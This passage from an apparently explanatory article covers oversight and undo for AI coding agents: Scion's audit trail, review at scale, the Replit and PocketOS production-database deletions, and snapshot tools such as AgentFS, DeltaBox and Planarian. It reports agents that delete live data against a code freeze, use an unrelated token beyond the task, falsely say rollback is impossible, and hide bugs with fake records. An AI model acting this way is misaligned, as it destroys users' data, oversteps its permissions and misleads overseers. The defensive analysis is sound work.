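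That design is older than Scion. In *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (2026), the blogger sunshowers, a former member of Meta's source control team, complained that Anthropic had failed to credit Mononoke, the server that team built. A follow-up, *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (2026), is blunter and says the copying was deliberate. typesanitizer notes that Anthropic added a credit for the changeset design after the first post drew attention. The ancestry is reassuring for anyone deciding whether to trust such a record, because Meta has stored history this way for most of a decade.

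### What centralizing changes for an auditor

Scion's largest gain over Git is that it removes the period before a push when an agent's commits are private. An agent using Git can make a commit, rewrite it and upload only the final version. In Scion, the server creates each changeset, and Anthropic says that changesets are "available everywhere, instantly". Edits that the agent hasn't yet committed are still local, however, so the faulty version of `cleanup.py` would be missing from Scion too. The server also performs rebases, which replace commits with new versions attached to a different parent. If it doesn't keep the replaced versions, an auditor will see less of the agent's earlier work.

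Slashdot's *Anthropic Reinvents Source Control As Claude Floods the World With Code* (2026) relays a report from The Register that internal tools can query Scion through a programming interface, without a local repository. An audit tool could find which changes touched the payment code last month without first downloading 100 gigabytes of history. Anthropic has also built what it calls a "rich source control IAM system". Identity and access management (IAM) software determines which accounts may do what.

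The drawback is that fewer outsiders can check the server. Anyone with a full Git clone can recompute diffs and blame, and would notice if the host rewrote old commits. A Scion client doesn't hold enough data for that, so its user has to rely on the server's answers. Centralizing makes the record more independent of the agents but more dependent on whoever runs the server. A company that mainly wants to watch its own agents may be happy with that, but an outside investigator, who might also want to check the company, would have more reason to object.

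The loss is smaller than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Typesanitizer says that no very large shared repository gives server and client equal roles in practice, even with Git, and Anthropic was already using partial copies before the move. Second, the new design could still include a hash chain. According to sunshowers, Mononoke's changesets contain the hashes of their parents, so anyone who had stored a recent identifier elsewhere could still detect a rewritten history. If Scion copied that feature too, Anthropic could give an outside auditor one identifier a day with almost no extra work.

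Claude both uses Scion and has helped build it. A Scion engineer whom Willison quotes calls Claude "by far the heaviest user", and TechSpot reports that an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview rewrote the pipeline that carried data from Git into Scion. Writing software for a record doesn't give a model control over the entries, but an auditor should ask whether the agents that commit to the repository can also change the server's code or its access rules, and whether a person has to approve such changes.

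### When nobody can read it all

Spending ten minutes reviewing each of 30,000 daily changes would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people doing nothing else for eight hours. Google's shared repository received about 40,000 changes on a typical workday around 2015, more than half of them from automated systems, but over 25,000 developers were using it. With agents, the number of changes grows much faster than the number of people. The engineering publication LeadDev reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, handles around 250 pull requests a month, while some studies put the average at 12. It also quotes Son Luong Ngoc's view that most AI labs now aim to run 1,000 coding agents for every ten supervising engineers.

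Many projects use a merge queue, which tests each change on top of the ones ahead of it before merging it into `main`. At 30,000 merges a day, a change arrives about every three seconds, so around 200 others would be waiting by the end of a ten-minute test. Anthropic found that it could not use a queue that locks the whole repository at this scale, and now relies more on automated tests between merge and deployment. Being on `main` is therefore weaker evidence that a change passed every test, and the decision to deploy becomes the more important checkpoint.

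A history is worth keeping even if nobody reads all of it. When something breaks, a developer can use bisect to find the responsible change among a day's 30,000 in fifteen rounds, use blame to trace a bad line to the change that introduced it, and revert that change. But this process starts with a visible failure, and a change that weakens a password check may break no test, so nobody would look for it.

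Automated review can look for such changes before they do harm. Anthropic extensively uses adversarial review, in which one model tries to find flaws in code written by another. The company calls it very effective but sometimes "myopic", and says that skilled engineers had to steer Claude away from complicating the system to meet hypothetical concerns. Willison, who sets Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against each other in his own projects, has had the same experience.

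This can help even when the reviewer is imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 30,000 daily changes are harmful, and that an automated reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 270 harmful changes and 297 harmless ones. People could read those 567 in about 95 hours, a day's work for twelve reviewers, instead of the 625 needed to read all 30,000. But 30 harmful changes would still get through every day. A model reviewing code from its own family may miss the mistakes that family tends to make, so those 30 wouldn't be a random sample. Using a different company's model as the reviewer should reduce that overlap, though both models may have learned from much of the same code.

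Reviewing changes one at a time, whether a person or a model does it, can also miss conflicts between diffs that each look fine on their own. Smol AI points out that two agents in separate workspaces can't overwrite each other's files, but neither will detect that both have changed the login rules or assigned the same number to different database updates.

The other common answer is to reserve human review for the code where a mistake would be worst. On GitHub, a project can list owners for particular files and folders, such as payment code, access rules and deployment scripts, and a protected branch can require an owner's approval before it accepts changes to them. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't avoid the rule by removing an owner in the same pull request. The list also needs an owner, because otherwise an agent could change it in an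 earlier pull request without an owner's approval.

If 1% of changes touched owned files, their owners would have 300 a day to read, or about 50 hours of work at ten minutes each. That is feasible for a large company, provided the owners don't approve them unread. The rule also depends on someone having predicted where harmful changes might appear. In the module-shadowing experiment, the planted code was in an extra file in the working folder, and a project could easily have no owner for a file like that. Giving every path an owner would fix this, but then people would again have to read all 30,000 changes.

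## Two deleted production databases and what the ability to undo is worth

Reverting a commit restored the faulty clean-up script but not the customer files it had damaged. Reverting a commit usually can't restore a company's live data either, because that data sits in a production database that Git doesn't track. Coding agents deleted two companies' production databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both companies got their data back, but the agent's account didn't help in either case. The first agent told its user that recovery was impossible, and the second deleted the backups along with the data.

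### How a database returns to an earlier moment

A crash halfway through a change can leave a database's files in a mixture of old and new. A transaction log guards against this if the database saves each entry to permanent storage before altering its main data files, a rule known as write-ahead logging. After a crash, the database reads the log and redoes whatever the data files lack. As Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains, the database therefore doesn't have to save every altered part of its data files each time a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all) finishes.

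Using the same log to return to a chosen moment is called point-in-time recovery. The administrator restores a full copy of the data files, called a base backup, and the database replays the log entries in order up to that moment. The log has to be unbroken from the start of the backup. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database program, writes its log in segments that are normally 16 megabytes each and recycles the old ones. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, the administrator therefore has to set up a command to copy each finished segment elsewhere before it is recycled.

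Suppose a car rental firm makes a base backup at 2:00, when it has 40 bookings. Here is a simplified version of that morning's log.

| Entry | Time | Change | Bookings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:05 | Add a booking for Ana | 41 |
| 2 | 9:20 | Move Ben's pick-up to Friday | 41 |
| 3 | 9:31 | Delete all bookings | 0 |
| 4 | 9:40 | Add a booking for Chloe | 1 |

The administrator stops the server, copies the damaged database somewhere safe, and puts the 2:00 backup in its place. PostgreSQL can end the replay just before a chosen transaction instead of just after it, so the administrator sets the stopping point to entry 3 and "before". The database applies entries 1 and 2 and stops with 41 bookings, including Ana's, and with Ben's new date. With the backup alone, the firm would have had 40 bookings and the wrong date for Ben.

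The restored database lacks Chloe's booking because she made it after the deletion, and recovery can't include the booking without also repeating the deletion. The administrator can find the booking in the copy of the damaged database and enter it by hand. If the restored data is wrong, PostgreSQL's documentation advises starting again from the first step, which is another reason to have kept that copy.

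By default, the replay runs to the end of the log, which would delete the bookings again. A standby server is a second machine that continuously replays the log so that it can take over if the first one fails. It would therefore lose the bookings moments after the original did.

PostgreSQL's method also restores every database on the server, not just one table. To recover only the bookings, an administrator could run the recovery on a spare machine and copy the missing rows to the live one, which would leave Chloe's booking alone. The log doesn't cover settings files that people edit by hand. PostgreSQL archives a segment of the log only when the segment is full, which may take hours on a quiet server, and anyone who destroys the server's disk before then also destroys the changes in that segment. To limit this loss, administrators can force a new segment every minute or so, though this uses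 more storage.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software company founders. In July 2025 he was building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language to Replit's coding agent. On July 18 he posted on X that the agent had deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later. In a post that appears in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". The agent could do so because the app had only one database. SaaStr admitted in its own account that the team had never imagined that the preview and the live app shared their data, but this was Replit's normal arrangement. When Replit later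 introduced separate databases, it acknowledged in its announcement, which PulseAugur excerpts, that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the feature anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post about the result: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

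Evidence from before the incident supports him. Replit's rollback ran on technology from the database company Neon. Two months before the incident, Soto (2025) explained in *Replit App History*, on Neon's site, that each checkpoint covered the database as well as the code, with up to seven days of history. The Stack (2025) found that Replit's quick-start documentation also listed database changes as reversible by rollback. The agent was therefore wrong about the product generally, not only about Lemkin's database.

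Press accounts were unclear about the recovery. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which could suggest that he had to work around the rollback feature, although he credited that feature in his own posts. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the agent deleted the data "without warning or rollback", so a reader would probably conclude that the data was gone.

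Lemkin called the agent's claim a lie. Masad said the agent had no access to the right internal documentation, which would explain why it was wrong about what the feature covered. This explains less well why the agent claimed to have destroyed every version, since that claim was about its own actions. The agent may have inferred it from its mistaken belief about the feature. Nothing Lemkin or Masad published establishes that the agent knew what it said was false.

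The Stack was skeptical, noting that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also thought "production" was an overstatement for an app he had built so quickly. The missing prompts make it harder to judge how clearly he had told the agent to stop, but not whether rollback worked.

Replit's main response was to give each app separate development and production databases and to confine the agent to the development database by default. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a replica, a copy that it can't write to. Replit also warns that a checkpoint rollback now never touches the production database, so the feature that recovered Lemkin's data would no longer restore live data. The owner has to use point-in-time recovery instead, which by default can return the production database to any second in the past seven days.

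### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on Saturday, April 25, 2026. He wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", which was April 24. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date.

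Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it ran into login details that didn't match. It looked for an API token, a password that a program sends with its requests, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used that token to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The request deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation.

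Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in a post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that the token was valid, so Railway's servers carried out the deletion as they would have for any other program. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required.

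Both points can be true, because Railway's narrower tokens limited where a program could act, while Crane wanted limits on what it could do there. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked this request. But the domains presumably belonged to the live service, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete that environment's disk.

Railway kept a customer's volume backups with the volume, so the same request cut PocketOS off from both. The most recent backup it could still access was three months old. Crane restored that backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from emails, calendars and Stripe payment records while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

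Railway recovered the rest of the data. It keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, in case of events such as a data center failure. Abdelwahab mentions these backups and reports that the customer has all its data again, but does not say which copy Railway used. He also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on screen, which could mean that Railway had erased them or only hidden them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 post announcing the recovery.

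Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane was describing the time since the deletion. When he wrote, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again on the old backup by then, but three months of its data remained missing until about April 27.

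Railway already had a way to undo such a deletion. When a person deleted a volume on its website, a background job scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later, as Abdelwahab describes in another post. Requests from programs skipped this delay, and Railway knew that they did. In a support thread from April 13, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for any surviving copy of a lost volume. An employee replied that the `volumeDelete` request "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. Eleven days later, PocketOS's agent sent the same kind of request. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions and to backups.

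### What rests on the agents' own accounts

Both founders questioned their agents afterwards and published the answers, which are the only public source for some details of each story.

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted production data | Lemkin and Masad |
| The command was `npm run db:push` | The agent |
| It destroyed records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent; SaaStr repeats the figures |
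| It "panicked" after seeing empty query results | The agent |
| The Replit rollback worked | Lemkin; earlier documentation agrees that it could |
| PocketOS's agent sent `volumeDelete` with an account-wide token | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent |

The agent's answer is weaker evidence than the confession "on the record, in writing" that Crane takes it to be, because the agent produced it on request after the event, much as it would write a closing message. Some of it can be checked. Crane confirms that the rule the agent quoted against destructive commands matches its instructions, and the transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. But no log could show what the agent had assumed about staging, and its statement may be a plausible reconstruction, like the reports with gaps filled from an abandoned plan.

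The details that matter most for prevention can be checked without relying on the agents' accounts. Railway received the request, so it could confirm what the request was and which token came with it. Its engineers also knew what that token could access and where the backups were. For Replit, a database log would show which command ran, and counting the restored records would test the agent's totals.

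### Backups that the same credential can't delete

If a credential can delete both the data and its backup, the backup is not independent of whoever holds that credential. Crane describes the flaw as the backup's location on the same disk as the original. Moving it to another disk would have protected PocketOS against a disk failure but might not have stopped this agent, because a token with power over the whole account could have deleted the second disk with a second request. The disaster backups presumably survived because no customer's token could delete them.

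Nobody at PocketOS gave the agent that token, so a company that checked only the permissions it had assigned to the agent would have missed the danger. It is safer to assume that an agent can use every password or token in every file it can read, and to check, for each backup, whether any of them could be used to delete it.

The power to change a backup's settings can be as destructive as the power to delete the backup. On Replit, an owner can set the recovery window from six hours to 28 days, depending on the plan, or turn it off. Replit warns that lengthening the window later doesn't restore expired history. An agent that could shorten the window to six hours could therefore make last week's data unrecoverable.

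PostgreSQL's archive needs similar care. The command that copies log segments runs under the same operating-system account as the database server. PostgreSQL recommends a command that won't overwrite existing files, but this guards mainly against accidents, such as two servers writing to one folder. Someone using that account could still delete the folder with a different command. It is safer to send the segments to storage that is under a separate account, accepts new files from the server, and blocks deletion of any file until it reaches a set age.

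Railway's 48-hour delay also protects data by leaving time to object. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have been more than enough for PocketOS. It would help less if nobody was watching. A deletion requested at 3 p.m. on a Friday becomes final at 3 p.m. on Sunday, before a company that is closed for the weekend would notice it. The delay also gives no protection if the token that requests a deletion can shorten the wait.

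Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That is sensible for something as rare as deleting a production disk, but people who have to approve every small step soon stop reading what they approve.

A practice restore without the volume would have been less work than any of this, and it would have shown PocketOS that its newest usable backup was three months old. Other Railway customers took Crane's post as a warning about their own backups. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one customer reports adding a second backup system to the standard one.

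### Putting a figure on undo

Let *p* be the chance that an agent makes a serious error in a given month and *L* the loss if nobody can reverse the error. Without a way to undo it, the expected monthly loss is *pL*.

Now suppose that the company keeps snapshots at a monthly cost of *s*. Let *q* be the chance that someone notices an error in time and that it lies within the snapshots' reach. The company then pays only the cost of restoring, *r*. Otherwise it still loses *L*. The expected monthly cost becomes

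*p*[*qr* + (1 − *q*)*L*] + *s*.

Subtracting this from *pL* gives the value of undo, *pq*(*L* − *r*) − *s*. It is positive if the loss avoided, multiplied by the chance of avoiding it, exceeds the cost of the snapshots.

These figures are illustrative and do not come from either incident. A small company faces a 1% monthly chance of an error that would cost it $200,000 if it could not be undone. Restoring the data from a snapshot costs $2,000 in staff time and lost business, and keeping snapshots costs $100 a month. Without undo, the expected loss is $2,000 a month.

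| *q* | Expected monthly cost with snapshots | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $318 | $1,682 |
| 0.5 | $1,110 | $890 |
| 0 | $2,100 | −$100 |

With *q* at 0.9, the snapshots would pay for themselves even if the monthly chance of an error were only 0.056%, or about one error in 150 years. The bottom row describes a company that pays for snapshots but gets nothing from them, because its backups are lost along with its data. Railway's volume backups belonged in that row for the error that PocketOS's agent made, although Crane did not know this.

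Small increases in *q* save far more here than faster restoration. Halving the cost of a restore would save $9 a month, while raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95, perhaps by keeping a longer history, would save $99. The company should keep the longer history if it costs an extra $50, but it shouldn't spend another $50 to raise *q* from 0.95 to 0.96, since that would save about $20.

An agent's false report can lower *q* even when the snapshots are perfect. According to SaaStr, the agent's claim that rollback was impossible "nearly prevented data recovery". If agents always made this claim after an error, and half of their users believed it and gave up, *q* in the illustration would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected cost would rise from $318 to $1,209 a month. Written recovery instructions that people can find without asking the agent would avoid most of that increase.

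The formula oversimplifies by treating every error as either fully recoverable or a total loss. PocketOS was in between for a weekend, when its service worked but its data had a three-month gap. The formula also uses averages, which don't reflect that a $200,000 loss might close a small company. Such a company should be willing to pay more for snapshots than the expected saving.

### What a restore leaves undone

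Restoring a database doesn't undo the disclosure of its data. If an agent copies customer records to a public web page, the company can take the page down, but it can't retrieve the copies that strangers have made. For such errors, *q* is zero however quickly someone notices. If a fifth of the serious errors in the illustration were disclosures, and the company could reverse 90% of the rest, *q* would be 0.72 overall and the expected cost would be about $674 a month, more than twice the $318 in the table.

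Deleting a whole database stops the service, so people notice, but false data can go unnoticed for much longer because it doesn't interrupt anything. Lemkin also reported that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. If an agent mixed a few such records into a real customer list and nobody looked for eight days, every version in a seven-day recovery window would include them.

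Restoring a database can also destroy good data. Replit warns that a point-in-time restore replaces the live data, and that the owner can afterwards restore to an earlier point but not a later one. An owner who misjudges when the error happened could therefore permanently lose a day's orders. To reduce this risk, Replit lets owners browse the database as it stood at an earlier time before they restore it.

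Restoring a database doesn't roll back other companies' systems. After Crane restored the old backup, PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts, but Stripe was still charging them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. Railway's recovery presumably shortened that work, but it also left PocketOS with two versions of its data that somebody had to combine. One ended on Friday afternoon, and the other contained the weekend's repairs.

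A rollback can remove evidence of why it was necessary. Soto explains that Replit's checkpoints include the agent's memory and conversation, so a rollback returns the agent to what it knew before the mistake. This helps the work continue, but the conversation is where an investigator would look for the agent's instructions and stated reasons. The agent also won't remember the error and could easily repeat it. Saving a separate copy of the conversation before rolling back would preserve the evidence.

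### Whether undo invites carelessness

Companies that sell undo features encourage users to take more risks. Soto promises users that they can work with Replit's agent "without fear" because they can always roll back, although the same post gives a limit of about seven days. Replit tells users they can "confidently experiment". Some of this risk-taking is the purpose of the feature, since trying three designs and discarding two is a good way to build an app. But users may also give agents access the agents don't need, or stop checking the results.

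The formula shows roughly how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of snapshots. In the illustration, with *q* at 0.9, the monthly chance of an error would have to rise from 1% to 8.7% before the company was worse off than without them. With *q* at 0.5, a rise to 1.9% would be enough. Carelessness can also lower *q*, because people who trust the undo button may check the agent's work less closely. If the chance of an error doubled to 2% while *q* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected cost would be $2,120 a month, compared with $2,000 for a more careful company with no snapshots.

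Neither incident is good evidence that this happens. Lemkin learned only after the deletion that rollback covered his database, so it can't have made him careless beforehand. He did return to the agent on July 19, the day after he first reported the deletion, and on July 20 he complained that it had broken another code freeze. But by then he had become more wary and was publicly demanding better separation between test and live data. Crane may have relied on Railway's backups. If so, his mistake was to think he had protection he lacked, which is a different problem from taking risks because the protection is good.

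The evidence that people will give up safety for convenience is clearer. After Replit separated development from production, a user on its forum called the change "a little annoying" for an app under active development and asked how to go back. Replies in the thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, suggested asking the agent to use one database for both, or pasting the development database's login details into the live app. Either would recreate the arrangement that let an agent delete Lemkin's data.

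## Snapshots of files, processes and databases

Replit's rollback could recover Lemkin's app because each checkpoint covered the database as well as the code. Many systems for undoing an agent's work cover less, and some save only files. That is enough for an agent that edits documents, but not for one that also starts programs, changes a database or relies on settings in an open terminal.

### A separate layer for changes

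An overlay filesystem places an empty layer over an existing folder and saves every change in that layer. Programs can use the two layers as one ordinary folder. AgentFS, an open-source tool from the database company Turso, works this way, and Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes the rules. When an agent reads a file, AgentFS looks in the change layer first and then in the original folder. The first time the agent edits a file, AgentFS copies the whole file into the change layer and edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, AgentFS adds a marker called a whiteout to the change layer, which hides the file from the agent but leaves the original in place.

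If the bookkeeper's agent had worked inside AgentFS, the clean-up script would have created a whiteout for `may.pdf`, and the invoice itself would have survived. The bookkeeper could have listed the agent's changes with `agentfs diff`. They could also have discarded all the changes by deleting one file, because AgentFS keeps the whole change layer in a small database.

The change layer takes little space if the changed files are small. In Turso's example, a 10-gigabyte project with 1 megabyte of changes needs a change layer of about 1 megabyte. That holds for a project made of many small files, but if the agent corrects one line in a 2-gigabyte data file, the change layer needs 2 gigabytes.

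Turso leaves users to apply the changes they want to keep, by hand or with a script. A colleague can keep editing the original folder in the meantime, so the user may have to merge two versions of the same file.

An overlay with one change layer holds only the latest version of the agent's work. To save an intermediate version, the system has to freeze that layer and put a new one on top. Finding an unchanged file then requires searching through more layers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, tested this with OverlayFS, the overlay system built into Linux. It became slower as snapshots accumulated and failed at about 50.

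### Saving only the blocks that change

The simplest snapshot is a full copy. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the project folder before any command that might change it. If the command ends with an error, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy. The sandbox makes no copy for commands on a list of harmless ones and refuses to run those on a list of destructive ones.

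Yan timed how long it took to install a software package in a 250-megabyte project: 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports the difference of about 1.8 seconds as a 14.5% overhead, but it is 39% of 4.69 seconds. The delay in seconds is more useful than either percentage because it depends mainly on the size of the folder. At the same copying speed, a 10-gigabyte project would add more than a minute to every such command.

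The sandbox restored the folder in all 20 trials in which a command failed. But it probably would not have saved the May invoice, because a script that deletes the wrong file usually finishes without an error, and the sandbox would then have thrown away the only copy.

Copy-on-write storage makes the copying unnecessary. Filesystems such as ZFS apply it to small blocks within a file, so correcting the line in the 2-gigabyte file would use a few new blocks instead of another 2 gigabytes.

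Overlays can also benefit from block sharing. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds an overlay on XFS, a filesystem that lets two files share blocks, so the first edit to a file no longer duplicates all of it. In a replay of coding agents' edits to files of 128 to 256 kilobytes, block sharing cut disk writes from about 320 to 174 kilobytes per edit.

Zhong and colleagues object to relying on ZFS for agents, partly because restoring a snapshot can discard other people's work. ZFS also needs its own disk format, so users have to move their existing files before it can protect them.

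### Branching a database along with the code

A database branch is a copy-on-write copy of a database. Neon, the company whose technology Replit's rollback used, keeps a database's recent history and can create a branch from any moment in it. The branch shares its data with the original until one of them changes. An agent could delete every table on the branch without affecting the original.

Soto describes what Replit did when a user wanted to preview a checkpoint from three days earlier. Replit asked Neon for a branch at the checkpoint's timestamp. Neon started a temporary server for the branch, so anything the old version of the app wrote would stay out of the live database. Replit then loaded the checkpoint's Git commit, built the app from it and connected it to the branch. The user could try the app as it had been. To restore the checkpoint permanently, Replit made the branch the app's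 main database.

A rollback has to restore code and data together because the code must match the structure of the database. Suppose an agent renames a database column from `phone` to `mobile` and updates the code to match. Restoring only the code or only the database would then cause an error, because the app would query a column that doesn't exist.

Replit has changed this arrangement since Soto wrote about it in May 2025. It has hosted new development databases on its own system, Helium, since December 4, 2025, but still uses Neon for production databases. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now restores the database only if the user selects "Database" under the additional options. This default protects newer data when the user only wants to undo a code change, but it also makes the `phone` and `mobile` mismatch easy to produce by accident.

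The checkpoints are less independent of the agent than the databases are. Replit's agent creates them when, for example, it completes a feature or is about to try to fix a serious problem, and AI writes their descriptions. A description like "Added customer search" is therefore another report of the agent's work. The saved files and data are better evidence, because a user can compare two checkpoints without relying on the descriptions.

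### Programs that keep the discarded version

Restoring files does not change programs that are already running. Columbia University's DAPLab uses the example of an agent that has reproduced a bug in a web app and wants to try several fixes. Suppose it first upgrades a library and restarts the app's server to load the new version. The page still looks wrong, so the agent restores the files from before the upgrade and tries changing the page's layout code instead.

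The old library is back on the disk, but the server still has the new one in memory. The page now works, and the agent reports that the layout change fixed the bug. But the fix needed the new library too, so the bug returns the next time the server restarts. A reviewer who compared the files before and after would have found only the layout change, which matches the agent's report.

Restarting every program after a restore would prevent this, but the agent might then have to log in again, reload its data and repeat the steps that reproduced the bug. Dong and colleagues timed a method that copied the files back, restarted the program that carries out the agent's commands, and repeated the earlier commands. It took 14.2 seconds on average, and copying the files accounted for only 4% of that.

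The alternative is to save the programs' memory. CRIU, a widely used Linux tool, pauses a program, writes its memory and a list of its open files to disk, and can later recreate the program from this record. A virtual machine snapshot does the same for a whole simulated computer, including its operating system, so it usually saves far more data.

A snapshot of files and memory can still miss the state of a terminal session, which includes the current folder and any settings the agent has made, such as a variable that turns on debugging. Many sandboxes start a new terminal for every command, which loses these settings. Others keep the terminal open but can't restore it properly, because a command-line program is attached to a terminal device outside the program's own memory.

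DAPLab released two open-source snapshot tools in June 2026. StateFork is a common set of commands for creating, saving and restoring an agent's environment. It works with existing systems such as Docker, which packages programs in isolated containers, so a developer can switch between them without rewriting the agent. Waypoint is DAPLab's own system for use with StateFork. It tracks file changes, saves running processes and preserves the terminal session, so an agent that restores a snapshot can carry on typing where it left off.

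DAPLab compared several systems on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The agent used tree search, which means trying several next steps from one state, scoring the results and returning to the most promising state. With Docker, which saved only files, it did about as well as an agent that made 20 separate attempts from the beginning and kept the best. Those 20 attempts solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. With Waypoint, the tree-search agent matched that result in under ten minutes and then exceeded it.

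The agent did worse with a version of Podman, another container system, that saved files and process memory but not the terminal. DAPLab attributes this to slower snapshots and to the missing terminal, which confused the agent. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, so it is weak evidence that saving process memory without the terminal is worse than saving only files. It is better evidence that an agent needs fast and fairly complete snapshots to benefit from returning to an earlier state.

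### Making a snapshot after every step affordable

An agent that may need to return to any earlier step has to save its environment after each one. Most of the environment will be the same as before. In the coding searches that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of the files. Their sandbox, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes.

To snapshot files, DeltaBox freezes the overlay's current change layer and adds an empty one above it. An ordinary overlay can't do this while programs have files open, because its set of layers is fixed from the start. DeltaBox can switch layers while programs are running, and it redirects each open file to the right layer the next time a program uses it.

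To snapshot memory, DeltaBox uses fork, an operation in which a program copies itself. Forking is quick because the two copies share their memory until one changes it. DeltaBox suspends the new copy and keeps it as the snapshot. To restore the snapshot, it ends the current program, switches to the old file layers and forks a fresh program from the suspended copy. The fresh program receives its next command only after both files and memory are in place. In the background, CRIU writes a slower copy to disk, which DeltaBox can use if it had to remove the suspended program to free memory.

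Dong and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded tree searches on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. E2B and CubeSandbox are sandbox systems that save whole virtual machines.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
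| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

These differences mattered over a whole search. In 12 replayed searches, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time that the model and its commands took, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox added 74–104%.

Some of DeltaBox's speed comes from running all the branches of a search in one virtual machine, whereas E2B and CubeSandbox give each branch its own. The branches in DeltaBox share an operating system that DeltaBox doesn't save, so if one branch damages the operating system, restoring an earlier snapshot won't repair it. DeltaBox also doesn't restore files outside the folder that holds the task's code, or undo anything the agent has done to an outside service.

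*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a sandbox's entire file system with ZFS and its processes with CRIU. The system waits for any running tool call to finish, then freezes every process in the sandbox until it has saved both parts, so the files and the memory belong to the same moment. It can also reverse some changes to an outside database, by making a new change that offsets the earlier one rather than by restoring a snapshot.

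CRIU can normally save only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, but after a restore it has to save all the memory again. This makes it a poor fit for an agent that often restores earlier snapshots. Guo and colleagues enabled CRIU to keep saving only the changes after a restore, which made the first snapshot 11 times faster for a program with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers measured how much running time snapshots added on nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench and 16 tasks from DevOps-Gym in which an agent builds or configures software. An agent did each task once, and the researchers then replayed its commands with no snapshots, with a Planarian snapshot after every tool call, and with Podman's full snapshots. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, Planarian added 1% to the running time and full snapshots added 20%. On the DevOps-Gym tasks, Planarian added less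 than 3% and full snapshots added 59%.

Planarian's result depends partly on models being slow. It takes its snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so a snapshot adds no delay if it finishes before the reply arrives. Much slower snapshots can also run largely within this wait. In a tree search on the nine Terminal-Bench tasks, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole run took only 9% longer. Faster models would shorten the wait, and the choice of method would matter more.

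### YoloFS and changes that wait for approval

Developers call it "YOLO mode" when they let an agent run without asking permission. Many turn it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests, most of which show a command but not its effect on their files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS so that the agent can run freely and the user can review the results before they take effect.

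The study began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of the 207, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the report showed whether the user recovered, 40% of users permanently lost some or all of the affected data or could not reverse the effect. Where it showed the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing was wrong.

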